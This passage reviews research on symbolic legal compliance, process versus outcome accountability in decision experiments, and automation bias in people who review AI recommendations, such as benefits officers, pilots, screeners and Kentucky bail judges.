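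In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Lauren Edelman, Linda Krieger and colleagues examined how judges treat employers' formal structures, such as grievance procedures and anti-discrimination policies. In a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999, they recorded whether the judge mentioned these structures, considered them relevant, and deferred to them. A judge deferred by treating a structure's existence as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether it worked. Deference became more common over time. It was most likely when the plaintiff had little clout and when the legal theory required the judge to rule on features of the organization itself.

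Edelman had spent two decades developing an explanation. Discrimination law is vague about what an employer must do, so personnel managers and lawyers devise procedures that look like compliance, and other employers copy them. Once the procedures are common, judges come to see them as what a responsible employer does, and their rulings give the remaining employers a reason to adopt them. Employers therefore help write the standard they later have to meet. Structures that satisfy outsiders but leave everyday treatment unchanged amount to *symbolic compliance*. This differs from a hollow record, which describes a single decision falsely, because it can involve a real office with real staff that has no effect on how managers behave.

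The study examines judges, not workplaces, and a grievance procedure may work even if the judge never asks whether it does. Written opinions also leave out the many disputes that settle or never reach a court. The sample stops in 1999, so it provides almost no evidence of how judges applied the defense created in 1998. The study does show that judges were already inclined to accept procedures at face value before the Supreme Court gave them a formal reason to consider such procedures.

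Frank Dobbin and Alexandra Kalev have the best evidence on the workplaces themselves. They report that by 1997, 95 percent of American companies had a grievance procedure for harassment and 75 percent had training. In *The Promise and Peril of Sexual Harassment Programs* (2019), they followed 805 companies over 32 years. Reliable counts of harassment do not exist, so they tracked the number of women in management instead. They reasoned that harassed women often quit, so a program that works should help a company keep them.

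The number of women managers fell after employers introduced new grievance procedures. It also fell after training for all employees, which tends to list forbidden behavior and treat the men attending as suspects. It rose after training for managers, which taught them to notice trouble and step in. The effects varied with how many women already held management jobs.

The number of women managers depends on much besides harassment, and companies do not adopt programs at random. A firm might introduce a grievance procedure because a problem is already driving women away. Following the same companies over time reduces this concern but does not remove it. Still, the finding fits with surveys in which people who file complaints often report retaliation and seldom report satisfaction. The result is uncomfortable for the courts because the 1998 defense most directly rewards grievance procedures.

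### Can a formality gain substance?

Some sociologists reply that a procedure adopted for show can come to have real effects. A company that sets up an equal-opportunity office to impress a judge has to hire someone to run it. That person may believe in the job, collect figures that embarrass managers, and use the threat of a lawsuit to get things done. Edelman herself found some support for this in a 1999 study with Stephen Petterson. Equal-opportunity offices did not make workforces more diverse on their own, but employers that had them did more to recruit women and minorities, and that recruiting did increase diversity.

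An earlier study by Kalev, Dobbin and Erin Kelly, *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), supports the same conclusion. They matched surveys of 708 private workplaces with the figures those workplaces reported to the federal government between 1971 and 2002. Diversity training and diversity ratings in managers' evaluations did the least to increase the share of white women, Black women and Black men in management. Mentoring and networking did somewhat better. The broadest gains followed when employers made someone responsible for progress, through a task force, a staff position or a written plan with goals. Training, evaluations and mentoring all worked better in companies that had done this.

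Existing rules can also start to change practice when a new boss enforces them. Tim Hallett's *The Myth Incarnate* (2010) describes a city elementary school where official accountability standards had long had little to do with what happened in classrooms. When a new principal began to enforce them, teachers who had enjoyed a good deal of freedom changed their routines, and many were miserable about it.

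These studies show that an empty formality can later gain substance, but not that formalities generally improve with age. In each case, a particular person had the authority or the motive to use the rules, and Dobbin and Kalev's 32 years of data include many grievance procedures that had ample time to gain substance. A single school also cannot show how often this happens. Because it can happen, there is reason to look at who runs a procedure before calling it empty.

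### Where behavior changed

The answers to the three questions differ from one setting to the next.

| Rule or practice | More documents? | Different behavior? | Better results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Revlon* review in Delaware | Not measured | More bidders and rounds of bidding | Higher prices for sellers |
| *Revlon* review in other states | Not measured | No effect found | No effect found |
| Fairness opinions for targets | Yes, by most accounts | Unclear | No effect found |
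| Duty of oversight | Probably | Yes, according to Shiman, but how much is unknown | Not measured |
| Maine's guidelines for obstetrics | Yes | One practice improved | Not measured |
| Harassment grievance procedures | Yes | Unclear | Fewer women managers afterward |

The two *Revlon* rows come closest to a controlled comparison, because different judges applied the same rule. Behavior changed where directors expected someone who understood the business to examine the sale itself. That also explains why fairness opinions did so little for targets. Having one was largely enough to satisfy a court, so boards had little need for it to be informative.

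It also matters which step earns protection. A board that holds another round of bidding finds out what somebody would pay, and a doctor who follows the guideline for fetal distress treats the baby. But people can produce documents about deliberation without deliberating. Even a step that people actually carry out can fail. Grievance procedures involve real complaints and hearings, but the employee has to risk speaking up, often against someone with power over her career. Training for managers worked better, perhaps because it gave responsibility to people who could act.

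Another condition is that there must be something to change. In Maine, doctors who already followed the guidelines could only add a note saying so. An agency that rewards its benefits officers for reviewing AI recommendations would face the same limit if they already opened every bank statement. If they did not, it could ask them to phone the bank about any unusual deposit. Like a second bidder, the call can reveal something the officer did not know. A paragraph in the file about the factors she considered is less likely to do so, which makes it closer to a fairness opinion.

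## Do people decide better when judged on process or on results?

Boards, doctors and employers mostly choose their own procedures, which makes it hard to tell what effect those procedures have. Experimenters can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to be told that someone will evaluate either their reasoning (*process accountability*) or their results (*outcome accountability*). Both groups do the same task, and the experimenters compare how well they do it.

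### The early case for process

Psychologists who ran such experiments in the 1990s mostly favored process accountability. One influential experiment concerned sunk costs, meaning money already spent that can't be recovered. People often keep paying for a failing project because of what they have already spent on it. Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw reported in 1992 that people did this less when they expected to answer for how they decided, and tended to do it more when they expected to answer for the results. This is plausible, because someone who must answer for a project's results has a reason to delay making the loss final.

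In 1996, Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates found that outcome accountability made people's probability judgments vary more without following the facts any better. Process accountability improved calibration in their first experiment. Well-calibrated people are right about 70 percent of the time when they say they are 70 percent sure. In the second experiment, it improved discrimination, which is how well people's probabilities separate things that turn out true from things that don't. Both gains were modest, and Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) point out in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* that overall accuracy did not improve and that people under process accountability considered irrelevant information more often.

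Patil and colleagues describe two common explanations for the advantage of process accountability. One is that pressure to deliver a good result may make people so anxious that their thinking becomes rigid, while people who answer for their process feel safe as long as their method is defensible. The other is that process accountability directs attention to how to make a good decision. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter without telling him how.

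The sunk-cost finding has not been replicated so far. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2021, and records it as failed. Their first experiment followed the original materials and procedure as closely as possible. Their second used more participants and a stronger demand for an account. Neither kind of accountability had an effect in either experiment.

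### The audience matters

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, the psychologists who did most to establish the benefits of accountability, thought it improved thinking only under certain conditions, which they set out in a 1999 review. As Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017), people need to expect, before they decide, that they will answer to an audience they respect and whose views they don't know, and they must feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. If they don't know the audience's views, they can't take the easiest course and agree with them, so they have to anticipate objections from several directions, some of which may turn out to be good. Tetlock added that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment.

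Other research supports his caution. Hall (2015) reports that accountability has reduced cognitive biases in some studies and amplified them in others, and lists age stereotyping and flawed performance evaluations among its side effects. *Do the Right Thing*, which describes a simulated meeting at an advertising agency, explains how accountability can have harmful effects among professionals. An agency's research department tends to prefer quantitative analysis, while its creative department prefers empathy and personal judgment. Managers who have to justify themselves may default to the style their department approves of, whether or not it suits the decision.

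A benefits officer who knows that her manager trusts the AI does not meet Tetlock's conditions, because she knows what the manager wants to hear and, after approving 200 similar files, has a record to defend. Directors preparing for a Delaware lawsuit also know a lot about their audience, because judges publish their opinions and law firms circulate advice on what those judges look for in board minutes.

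Most participants in the early experiments did not know what the evaluators counted as good reasoning, so they had to find reasons that almost anyone would accept. Patil and colleagues point out that employees usually do know what their organization considers good practice, and can follow it even when it is inadequate. Similarly, an officer with a review form knows every question in advance.

Patil and colleagues also suspect that researchers treated the process groups with more respect than the outcome groups. Researchers usually promised people in the process groups an interview about their thinking, which suggests that their views matter. Many people in the outcome groups had no interview and just received money for good results. Some of the benefit of process accountability may have come from this difference in respect.

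### When clues interact

De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance*, also challenged the consensus, by varying the task. In three studies, participants made predictions from several clues. They did better under process accountability than under outcome accountability when each clue added its own amount to the answer, but not when the effect of one clue depended on another.

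De Langhe and colleagues attribute the difference to how people solve the two kinds of task. If the clues add up, people can work out how much each one counts and combine them, and process accountability made them better at this. If the clues interact, people do better by remembering similar cases, and process accountability did not improve their memory. Patil and colleagues cite the same research as evidence that outcome accountability improved performance on the harder tasks, but de Langhe and colleagues report only that process accountability had no advantage there.

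Hoffmann and colleagues tested both kinds of task with pictures of bugs. Participants estimated how toxic each bug was, on a scale from 0 to 50, from the length of its legs, antennae and wings and the number of spots on its back. Each feature had a value x from 0 to 5. In the simpler task, the toxicity y was:

y = 4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄

In the harder task, it was:

y = (4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄ + 2x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄) / 8.5

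Suppose that x₃ is the length of the wings. In the simpler task, each extra step of wing length always adds 2 points of toxicity. In the harder task, it adds about 0.2 points if the other three features are at 0 and about 9 points if they are at 5. Interpreting bank statements is often like the harder task. A $4,000 deposit is probably a wage if the same company pays it every month, but not if an insurer pays it once.

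Hoffmann and colleagues gave 144 people the harder task and 110 others the simpler one. During training, each person judged 250 bugs and saw the right answer after each one. After 20 randomly chosen judgments, people in one group had to justify their estimate well enough for someone else to reach the same one. The researchers expected that having to justify estimates would push people toward rules and away from memory, which would help in the simpler task and hurt in the harder one.

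The statistical tests did not support the idea that writing justifications helped people in the simpler task or hurt them in the harder one. On new bugs, the average error in the simpler task was 6.2 points for people who had written justifications and 5.8 for people who had not. In the harder task, it was 6.2 and 5.5. Justification did not change people's strategies either. People became slightly less confident in a judgment they had just justified, but their confidence recovered on the next bug.

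The amount of useful information in people's justifications had almost no relation to how accurate their judgments were, so a supervisor who read only the justifications could not have picked out the best judges. Short notes about bugs are very different from the minutes of a board meeting, but this result should worry anyone who wants to recognize careful review from written reasons.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested whether requiring people to justify their answers helps when they already have feedback and a reason to be accurate. The experiment does not compare process with outcome accountability, because every participant earned money for accuracy and learned the right answer each time. Even those who wrote no justifications were therefore to some extent accountable for results. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that process accountability may have looked good in earlier experiments partly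 because outcome accountability made people perform worse.

### Ten months of forecasting

Most of these experiments lasted a single session, which gave participants little chance to learn from their mistakes. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) followed 1,850 people who forecast world events from August 2014 to June 2015 in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The 137 questions included whether North Korea would test a long-range missile and whether Ebola would reach the European Union. Forecasters gave probabilities, which they could explain in writing and change until the answer was known. About a third worked alone and the rest worked in teams.

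Everyone first took the same 90-minute online course, which taught them, for example, to check how often similar events had happened. The researchers then randomly assigned them to three groups. They told the outcome group that only accuracy mattered. They told the process group that only the quality of their forecasting process mattered, so bad luck could not lower their scores. The third group had *hybrid accountability*, in which accuracy and process each counted for half the score.

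Half of each process score came from simple counts. The researchers had searched three earlier years of the tournament for habits that went with accuracy. For people who worked alone, they counted:

- how many forecasts a person made on each question, including updates
- how many links she put in each written explanation
- how many times she clicked on news stories
- how many explanations she marked as especially useful

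Forecasters knew roughly how this part of the score worked but not which habits counted. The other half came from ratings by trained forecasters who were not competing with them. On average, about 11 raters read each explanation without seeing who wrote it or what probability it supported. They scored it from 1 to 5 for how much it helped them and how well it applied what the course taught. Few employers can measure process this well, and courts have no comparable measure.

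The researchers measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, which is the sum of the squared differences between each probability and the truth, where the truth counts as 1 for the answer that came true and 0 for the others. Suppose a forecaster says there is a 75 percent chance of a missile test and a 25 percent chance of none. If the test happens, her score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. If it doesn't, her score is (0 − 0.75)² + (1 − 0.25)² = 1.125. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 2, and a forecaster who always answers 50–50 gets 0.5. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and a forecaster gets her best expected score by giving the probability she believes.

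| | Process | Hybrid | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | 609 | 622 | 619 |
| Brier score of the group's averaged forecasts | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| How often an explanation led a reader to change a forecast | 10.6% | 9.9% | 8.2% |
| Retention among people working alone | 78% | 82% | 86% |
| Retention among people in teams | 81% | 80% | 85% |

The outcome group was the most accurate and the process group the least. When each group's forecasts were averaged, the outcome group had a Brier score of 0.28 and the process group 0.33, where lower is better. On a question with two possible answers, someone would score 0.28 by always giving the correct answer a probability of about 63 percent, and 0.33 by giving it about 59 percent. When forecasters were scored individually, the difference was smaller and less certain. Process forecasters did slightly worse on the Brier score, but not on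 a simpler measure that doesn't square the errors.

Individuals in the process and outcome groups were about equally accurate on the early questions, and the outcome group pulled ahead on later ones. Chang and colleagues had expected process accountability to do better at first, because good guidelines save beginners from obvious mistakes. In the averaged forecasts, the outcome group's lead also grew while a question was open. Individuals in the hybrid group kept up with the outcome group throughout, although the researchers had worried that people facing two goals might focus on one and ignore the other.

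In all three groups, forecasters who said they used the course's methods more often were more accurate, so the guidelines were not at fault. Yet the process group, which had the strongest reason to use them, came last. Chang and colleagues think that people judged on results felt freer to experiment and so learned what worked, while being judged on process made people self-conscious and kept them close to standard practice. Another possibility is that good forecasters happen to update often and read a lot of news. Rewarding others for the same habits would then produce more updates and clicks without much more accuracy.

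Process accountability had a clear advantage in sharing knowledge because it did more to improve other people's forecasts. People in the process group expected someone to judge their explanations, and their explanations persuaded readers more often. Readers who changed their forecasts became more accurate 85 percent of the time. But each change improved accuracy by about the same amount whichever group the explanation came from, and the process group's own forecasts were no better. A reviewer who judges an overseer by her written reasons could easily mistake persuasiveness for accuracy.

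The experiment has several weaknesses. The outcome group received scores about three times a month and the process group only once a month, so the frequency of feedback could explain part of the gap. More people dropped out of the process group, and nobody knows how well they would have done had they stayed. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they could try only one version of each system, and that more detailed feedback might have helped the process group.

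The comparison with forecasters who had no accountability is much weaker. The researchers recruited these forecasters separately, through media coverage of the tournament and with fewer entry requirements, instead of assigning them at random from the same pool as the main groups. They also received no training or feedback. Their averaged forecasts scored 0.41, which makes any accountability look valuable, but the differences in recruitment and feedback might explain this poor score. Lack of training probably does not, since an outcome group without the course scored 0.27. Chang and colleagues' estimate that outcome accountability improved accuracy about twice as much as process accountability relies on this comparison, so it deserves little weight.

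### Nine experiments together

Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022), in *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, combined the tournament with eight other experiments, for a stated total of 1,080 participants. They found no statistically significant overall difference. Performance averaged 0.09 standard deviations higher under outcome accountability, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.21 higher under outcome accountability to 0.03 higher under process accountability.

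Sharon and colleagues then divided the experiments by task complexity. In six experiments with complex tasks, outcome accountability was better by 0.48 standard deviations. In three with simple tasks, process accountability was better by 0.96, a very large effect for this kind of research. They attribute the difference to the mental effort of answering for one's process, which people can spare on a simple task but may not have left on a complex one.

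This pattern agrees with de Langhe and colleagues in giving process accountability its advantage on simple tasks. The figures themselves are shaky, for several reasons:

- **Disagreement between experiments.** Sharon and colleagues estimate that 96 percent of the variation between the nine results reflects real differences and not chance. Within the complex and simple groups, the figure is still 92 and 84 percent. Complexity therefore leaves most of the disagreement unexplained, and an average of such different results does not predict much about a new task.
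- **Few simple tasks.** The estimate of 0.96 comes from one experiment on judging job interviews, one on predicting how applicants would perform in orderly work and one on inventing product ideas. Two doctoral candidates in nursing rated the complexity of each task, and they gave inventing products the lowest possible rating. Other raters might well have called it complex and changed the result.
- **Doubtful numbers.** The list of participants gives 207 and 215 people for the forecasting tournament and exactly the same numbers for an unrelated computer simulation, which suggests a copying error. For the tournament, it also reverses the two groups and leaves out everyone who worked in a team. The numbers in the list add up to 1,362, not 1,080. If the same mistakes entered the calculations, some experiments counted for more than they should have.
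- **Missing studies.** Neither of the experiments that did most to establish the early consensus is included. Sharon and colleagues had to drop Siegel-Jacobs and Yates because the published article lacked the necessary figures, and Simonson and Staw do not appear among the seven studies they used.

The direction of the finding is more credible than its size, because the direction has a plausible explanation and de Langhe and colleagues found part of the pattern within a single set of studies. But Hoffmann and colleagues found no benefit from justification even in a simple task, so the advantage of process accountability in simple tasks may depend on what one compares it with.

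*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) repeated a 1976 study by Staw on whether people put more money into a failing course of action when they were personally responsible for choosing it. The researchers fixed their plans in advance and found partial support for the original result. This suggests that Staw's later finding about accountability rests on a real tendency, but it does not settle whether process or outcome accountability works better, because the study tested responsibility for an earlier choice.

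### From scores to lawsuits

If process accountability works best on simple tasks, it may be least useful for the work that AI leaves to people. Chang and colleagues remark that the more precisely an organization can specify a good process, the easier it is to give the job to an algorithm. An agency that automates the income calculation still needs its benefits officer to interpret an unusual deposit. The meaning of that deposit depends on several other facts, and a checklist is unlikely to cover every combination of them.

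This does not mean that courts should judge overseers by results. Outcome accountability did well in a tournament where every question had a clear answer and forecasters learned their scores several times a month. Chang and colleagues say it is an open question whether it would do as well with fewer chances to learn. The benefits officer hears about an error months later, if the claimant appeals, and never hears about most errors that favor claimants. More than four years passed before a court found that the directors of Trans Union had been careless in selling the company, and few directors ever sell a second company where they could apply such a lesson.

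Legal liability also scores people differently from the Brier score, which counts every forecast and rewards caution and confidence equally when they are justified. Always predicting that nothing will happen improves a forecaster's score only if nothing happens. A lawsuit counts only decisions that visibly hurt someone, so the safest course for the benefits officer may be never to stop a payment. Experiments that always reward accuracy therefore cannot show how much defensive behavior an outcome standard would cause.

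No one in these experiments risked losing savings or a career. The forecasters volunteered for ten months of questions about world politics, so most of them presumably wanted to think hard, whereas the benefits officer may have 60 files to finish by Friday. In the model, a safe harbor matters because it changes whether she reads the files at all, but these experiments mostly measured how well people judged once they had agreed to do the task. The experiments also gave the process group a graded score, which always left room to improve. A safe harbor protects an officer who barely meets its requirements as much as one who spends an hour on the bank statements.

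An agency could copy the tournament more easily than a court could. It could check a sample of each officer's decisions, including approvals that nobody appealed, and tell her every month how many were right, so that she would learn about her mistakes while she still remembered the files. It could also ask colleagues who don't know the outcome to rate her reasons. Judging her on both would be a form of hybrid accountability. In the tournament, people under hybrid accountability were nearly as accurate as those judged on outcomes, and explained themselves nearly as persuasively as those judged on process.

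## Does accountability make people check AI advice?

The forecasters and bug judges in those experiments had to work out their own answers. Someone who receives a recommendation can skip that work, so accountability first has to get her to do it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to assume nothing is wrong when it gives no alert, instead of checking for oneself. Psychologists began to measure it in the 1990s, mostly in simulated cockpits, because pilots relied on automated monitoring long before caseworkers did.

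*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA from the late 1990s, describes an experiment with 80 students in a simple flight simulator. The students kept a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Over eight flights, 100 events required a response, such as pressing a button when a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that the gauges and map were always correct.

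The aid announced 94 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it left out, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, which the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Researchers call missing an event an *omission error* and following a wrong instruction a *commission error*.

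Students with the aid nevertheless did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it. The aid was right so often that its help outweighed the errors it introduced. On average, students with the aid thought it announced about 81 percent of events, well below the true figure. But those who made more errors agreed more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the task.

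The benefits officer makes a commission error when she approves a wrong recommendation to stop someone's payments. She makes an omission error when the AI doesn't flag a claimant who is owed more money and she never opens the file. Requiring her to review every recommendation doesn't prevent omission errors.

### Students and pilots

If people relax because the machine seems responsible, holding them accountable for the results might help. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in 2000, in *Accountability and automation bias*. Students made fewer errors when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. This finding still shapes advice about AI. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) warns that greater skill with AI does not reliably lower automation bias, then reports that these two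 kinds of accountability did.

Two years earlier, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had tested accountability on professional pilots of computerized aircraft and found no significant effect on their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors.

The results most likely differ because the pilots were already accountable for their decisions. A pilot who ignores her instruments can lose her license or her life, and a researcher's request for an explanation adds little to that. A student in a simulator has nothing at stake until someone gives her a reason to care. Maine's obstetricians were in a similar position to the pilots, since many already followed the guidelines the state wanted to encourage. The study of pilots may also have been too small to detect a modest effect.

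The finding about felt accountability is weaker than it looks, because the researchers noticed it after the experiment and had not assigned pilots to feel accountable. Conscientious pilots may both check more and describe themselves as accountable. If so, an airline that told its crews to feel responsible would not make them check more.

The pilots also tended to "remember" cues they had expected to see but that were not there. Someone can therefore honestly record a check they never made.

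*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* supports the result for students. Fifty-two undergraduates identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. The less reliable aid led to more identification errors, but not among students held accountable for their performance. With so few people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

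Telling people to check, without making them answer to anyone, seems to do less. In another of Skitka's experiments, 144 students flew the simulator alone or in pairs. Some were told that they could verify the aid's instructions, and others that they must. Half also saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every instruction. Neither these measures nor having a second crew member significantly reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed. Students who were taught about automation bias followed fewer, an average of 2.59 out of six compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they were no better at noticing events that the aid failed to announce.

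Agencies that want careful review often require officers to verify AI advice, put a reminder on the form and ask for a second signature. Skitka tested something close to each of these measures. Her participants were students who faced no penalty for ignoring the rule to verify, so an agency that enforced it might do better. But all three measures produce a record whether or not anyone checks the advice.

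### Fewer wrong approvals or fewer approvals?

An officer under pressure can reduce her wrong approvals by rejecting more recommendations, without checking any of them. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, distinguish how often people follow an AI from how well they choose when to follow it. They show that two changes to a system can improve accuracy equally even though one leads people to override the AI more often and the other less often.

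Suppose an advisor makes 100 recommendations, and 95 are right. One officer approves them all. A second is nervous and rejects 20 at random. A third reads the files and rejects three.

| Officer | Wrong recommendations rejected | Right recommendations rejected | Wrong approvals | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 5 | 95 |
| Rejects 20 at random | 1 | 19 | 4 | 77 |
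| Reads and rejects 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 96 |

The nervous officer catches 20 percent of the errors, an apparent improvement over zero, but she also rejects 20 percent of the correct recommendations, so she cannot tell good advice from bad. The officer who reads the files catches 40 percent of the errors and rejects about 1 percent of the correct recommendations. If a study reports only how many wrong recommendations people accepted, readers can't tell whether people judged the advice better or were just more suspicious of all of it.

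The total number of approvals may also not show which recommendations people accept. In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers’ biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat describe their earlier survey experiment, in which Dutch participants tended to follow algorithmic advice selectively, when it matched their stereotypes. An officer who did this might reject as many recommendations as a careful colleague but make most of her mistakes about one group of claimants.

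### Penalties for being wrong

In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) tested whether people use AI advice better when they have money at stake. About 300 people each judged whether 24 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each review, they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and then made a final choice. The AI was wrong about half of the reviews. A correct answer earned a 50-cent bonus. For some reviews, a wrong answer also cost 80 cents, and for others people had to answer within 30 seconds to earn the bonus.

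The penalty did not improve people's use of the advice, although the researchers had expected it to. When people had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer about 6 percent less often under the penalty, or 8 percent less often if ChatGPT had written an explanation of the AI's answer. Another statistical analysis did not confirm that pressure changed how people relied on the AI, so the penalty may have had no effect. The time limit did lower accuracy. People rushed, taking an average of 20 seconds although they had 30.

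The penalty may have failed because the task was so hard. People can tell fake hotel reviews from real ones only about 55 percent of the time, barely better than chance. In the model, an outcome standard rewards scrutiny only to the extent that it catches errors. If looking harder reveals almost nothing, a larger sanction mainly makes the officer more anxious. The students in the flight simulator, by contrast, could find the right answer by glancing at a gauge, so they needed only a reason to look.

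The officer's files include both kinds of problem. If the bank statement names an insurer beside the odd deposit, she is in the same position as the students, and accountability could help a great deal. If the bank has labelled the payout as salary, she is more like someone reading a hotel review, and no penalty will help her unless she can get more information.

### Explanations can shift the blame

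Designers often add explanations to an AI's recommendations so that people can check the reasoning. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment in which 200 people put items into price categories with an AI's help. Some of them also saw which features had influenced the AI's answer. The researchers counted how often people dropped a correct answer because the AI gave a wrong one, and how often they corrected a mistake because the AI gave the right answer.

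Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, and transparency had two opposing effects on how often people accepted wrong recommendations. People who found the AI more transparent were directly less likely to give up a correct answer for a wrong recommendation. But they also trusted the AI's competence more and assigned it more of the responsibility, and both attitudes were associated with accepting wrong recommendations. Matschak and colleagues found no comparable effects on how often people replaced their own wrong answer with a correct recommendation. They randomly assigned the explanations but not the trust or the sense of responsibility, so the evidence for those intermediate steps is weaker than the evidence that explanations made the AI seem more transparent.

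Jacqueline Lane, Léonard Boussioux and colleagues found something similar among people who screen innovations, in *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2024). For a global health competition run by MIT Solve, 72 experts and 156 other screeners assessed 48 proposals. Some screeners received recommendations from GPT-4, with or without a written rationale. On subjective criteria, screeners followed recommendations with a rationale 12 percentage points more often than those without one. On objective criteria, the rationale made no significant difference. Mouse movements suggested that screeners who engaged more deeply with the AI on subjective criteria overruled it more often.

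Nobody can be certain whether a subjective judgment about an innovation was right, so following the AI more often was not necessarily a mistake. But a persuasive rationale is attractive to an overseer who must justify her decision, because she can copy it into the file. An agency that receives well-written reasons for every approval may therefore be reading the AI's arguments rather than the overseer's.

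Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, examined how people's sense of responsibility changes as a system narrows their choices. Their 274 participants supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen always listed six actions, but participants could choose from all six, four, two or only one, depending on their group. The AI had ruled out the others as unsafe. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash, so everyone experienced a failure.

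Participants who could select only one action felt less responsible for the crash than those with two or six, who felt about equally responsible. People could always decline to act but did so in fewer than 2 percent of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone. Faas and colleagues warn designers against *pseudo-choices*, options on the screen that offer no real alternative. A benefits officer has only a pseudo-choice if she can formally reject a recommendation but has no time to investigate and no other decision to propose. Holding her accountable would blame someone who could not have prevented the harm.

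### Deciding before seeing the advice

A designer can make it harder to accept advice without thinking, instead of raising the stakes. *Cognitive forcing* does this by adding a step to the task that interrupts quick acceptance. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three versions in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), in which 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked.

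People relied less on wrong advice with these designs than with ordinary explanations. However, they gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, and people who enjoy thinking hard benefited more. A busy agency might therefore face complaints from the officers who most need the extra step.

Later evidence supports the general idea of deciding before seeing the AI's advice but leaves doubts about its use at work. Haduong and Smith cite a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues, in which a delay before the advice appeared made people less likely to give too much weight to what they saw first. In Haduong and Smith's own experiment, everyone had to answer before seeing the advice, and people still abandoned correct answers for wrong ones. This shows that an initial answer is weak protection for someone who has little confidence in it. Deciding first may still have helped, because the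 experiment had no comparison group that saw the advice first.

People can also cling to their first answer, a risk that Schoeffer and colleagues mention. People who do this would accept less of the advice, whether it was wrong or correct. If the advisor is right 95 times in 100 and the officer alone is right 80 times, a design that makes her more stubborn could easily add more errors than it removes. Deciding first also takes time on every file, including the great majority where the advice is right. But it produces a record of what she thought before the AI could influence her, which is harder to fake than a paragraph she writes afterward.

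### Kentucky's judges ignored the score and hid behind it

Kentucky's judges, unlike most participants in experiments that last an hour or so, have to defend their decisions in public. From June 2011, a state law required them to consider a risk score when they set bail. The score, a points total, predicted whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. If it was low or moderate, the law recommended release without money bail. Judges usually decided within a few minutes, after a telephone call with a court officer.

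Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, in a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018), report that releases rose by 4 percentage points, but would have risen by 37 if judges had followed every recommendation. The median judge overruled the recommendation about two-thirds of the time. The Intercept (2020) reports a 13-point increase in releases without money bail in the first months, but nobody oversaw how judges used the scores, and judges faced no penalty for ignoring them. Stevenson found in her own 2018 study that judges gradually returned to their old habits.

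These judges did not have the problem seen in the flight simulator, but their independence is not evidence that they checked the scores, because a judge can also reach an independent decision by ignoring the score. Judges also have a reason to reject advice to be lenient, because the public can see the mistake if a released defendant commits a crime, but nobody can show that a jailed defendant would have behaved well.

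Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, shows that the recommendation itself still had a considerable effect. Kentucky's judges could already hear the risk scores before June 2011, and she estimates that they used them in about 80 percent of cases. For those cases, the law added a recommendation but no new prediction, so the recommendation should have changed nothing if judges cared only about information.

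Albright compared cases with low and moderate scores, which received a recommendation, with high-risk cases, which did not. Decisions not to require money bail increased by about 50 percent in the first group relative to the second. After allowing for the cases in which judges had not used the scores before, she attributes an increase of 30 to 40 percent to the recommendation in cases near the cutoff. Decisions not to require money bail also rose by 15 percentage points for people accused of minor offenses who had no risk factors, even though a score could give a judge almost no new information about them.

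Albright's estimates and the 4-point rise in releases are compatible. Many defendants who have to post money bail pay it and go home, so a judge who stops requiring it does not always free someone who would have stayed in jail. The two results also cover different time periods and groups of cases.

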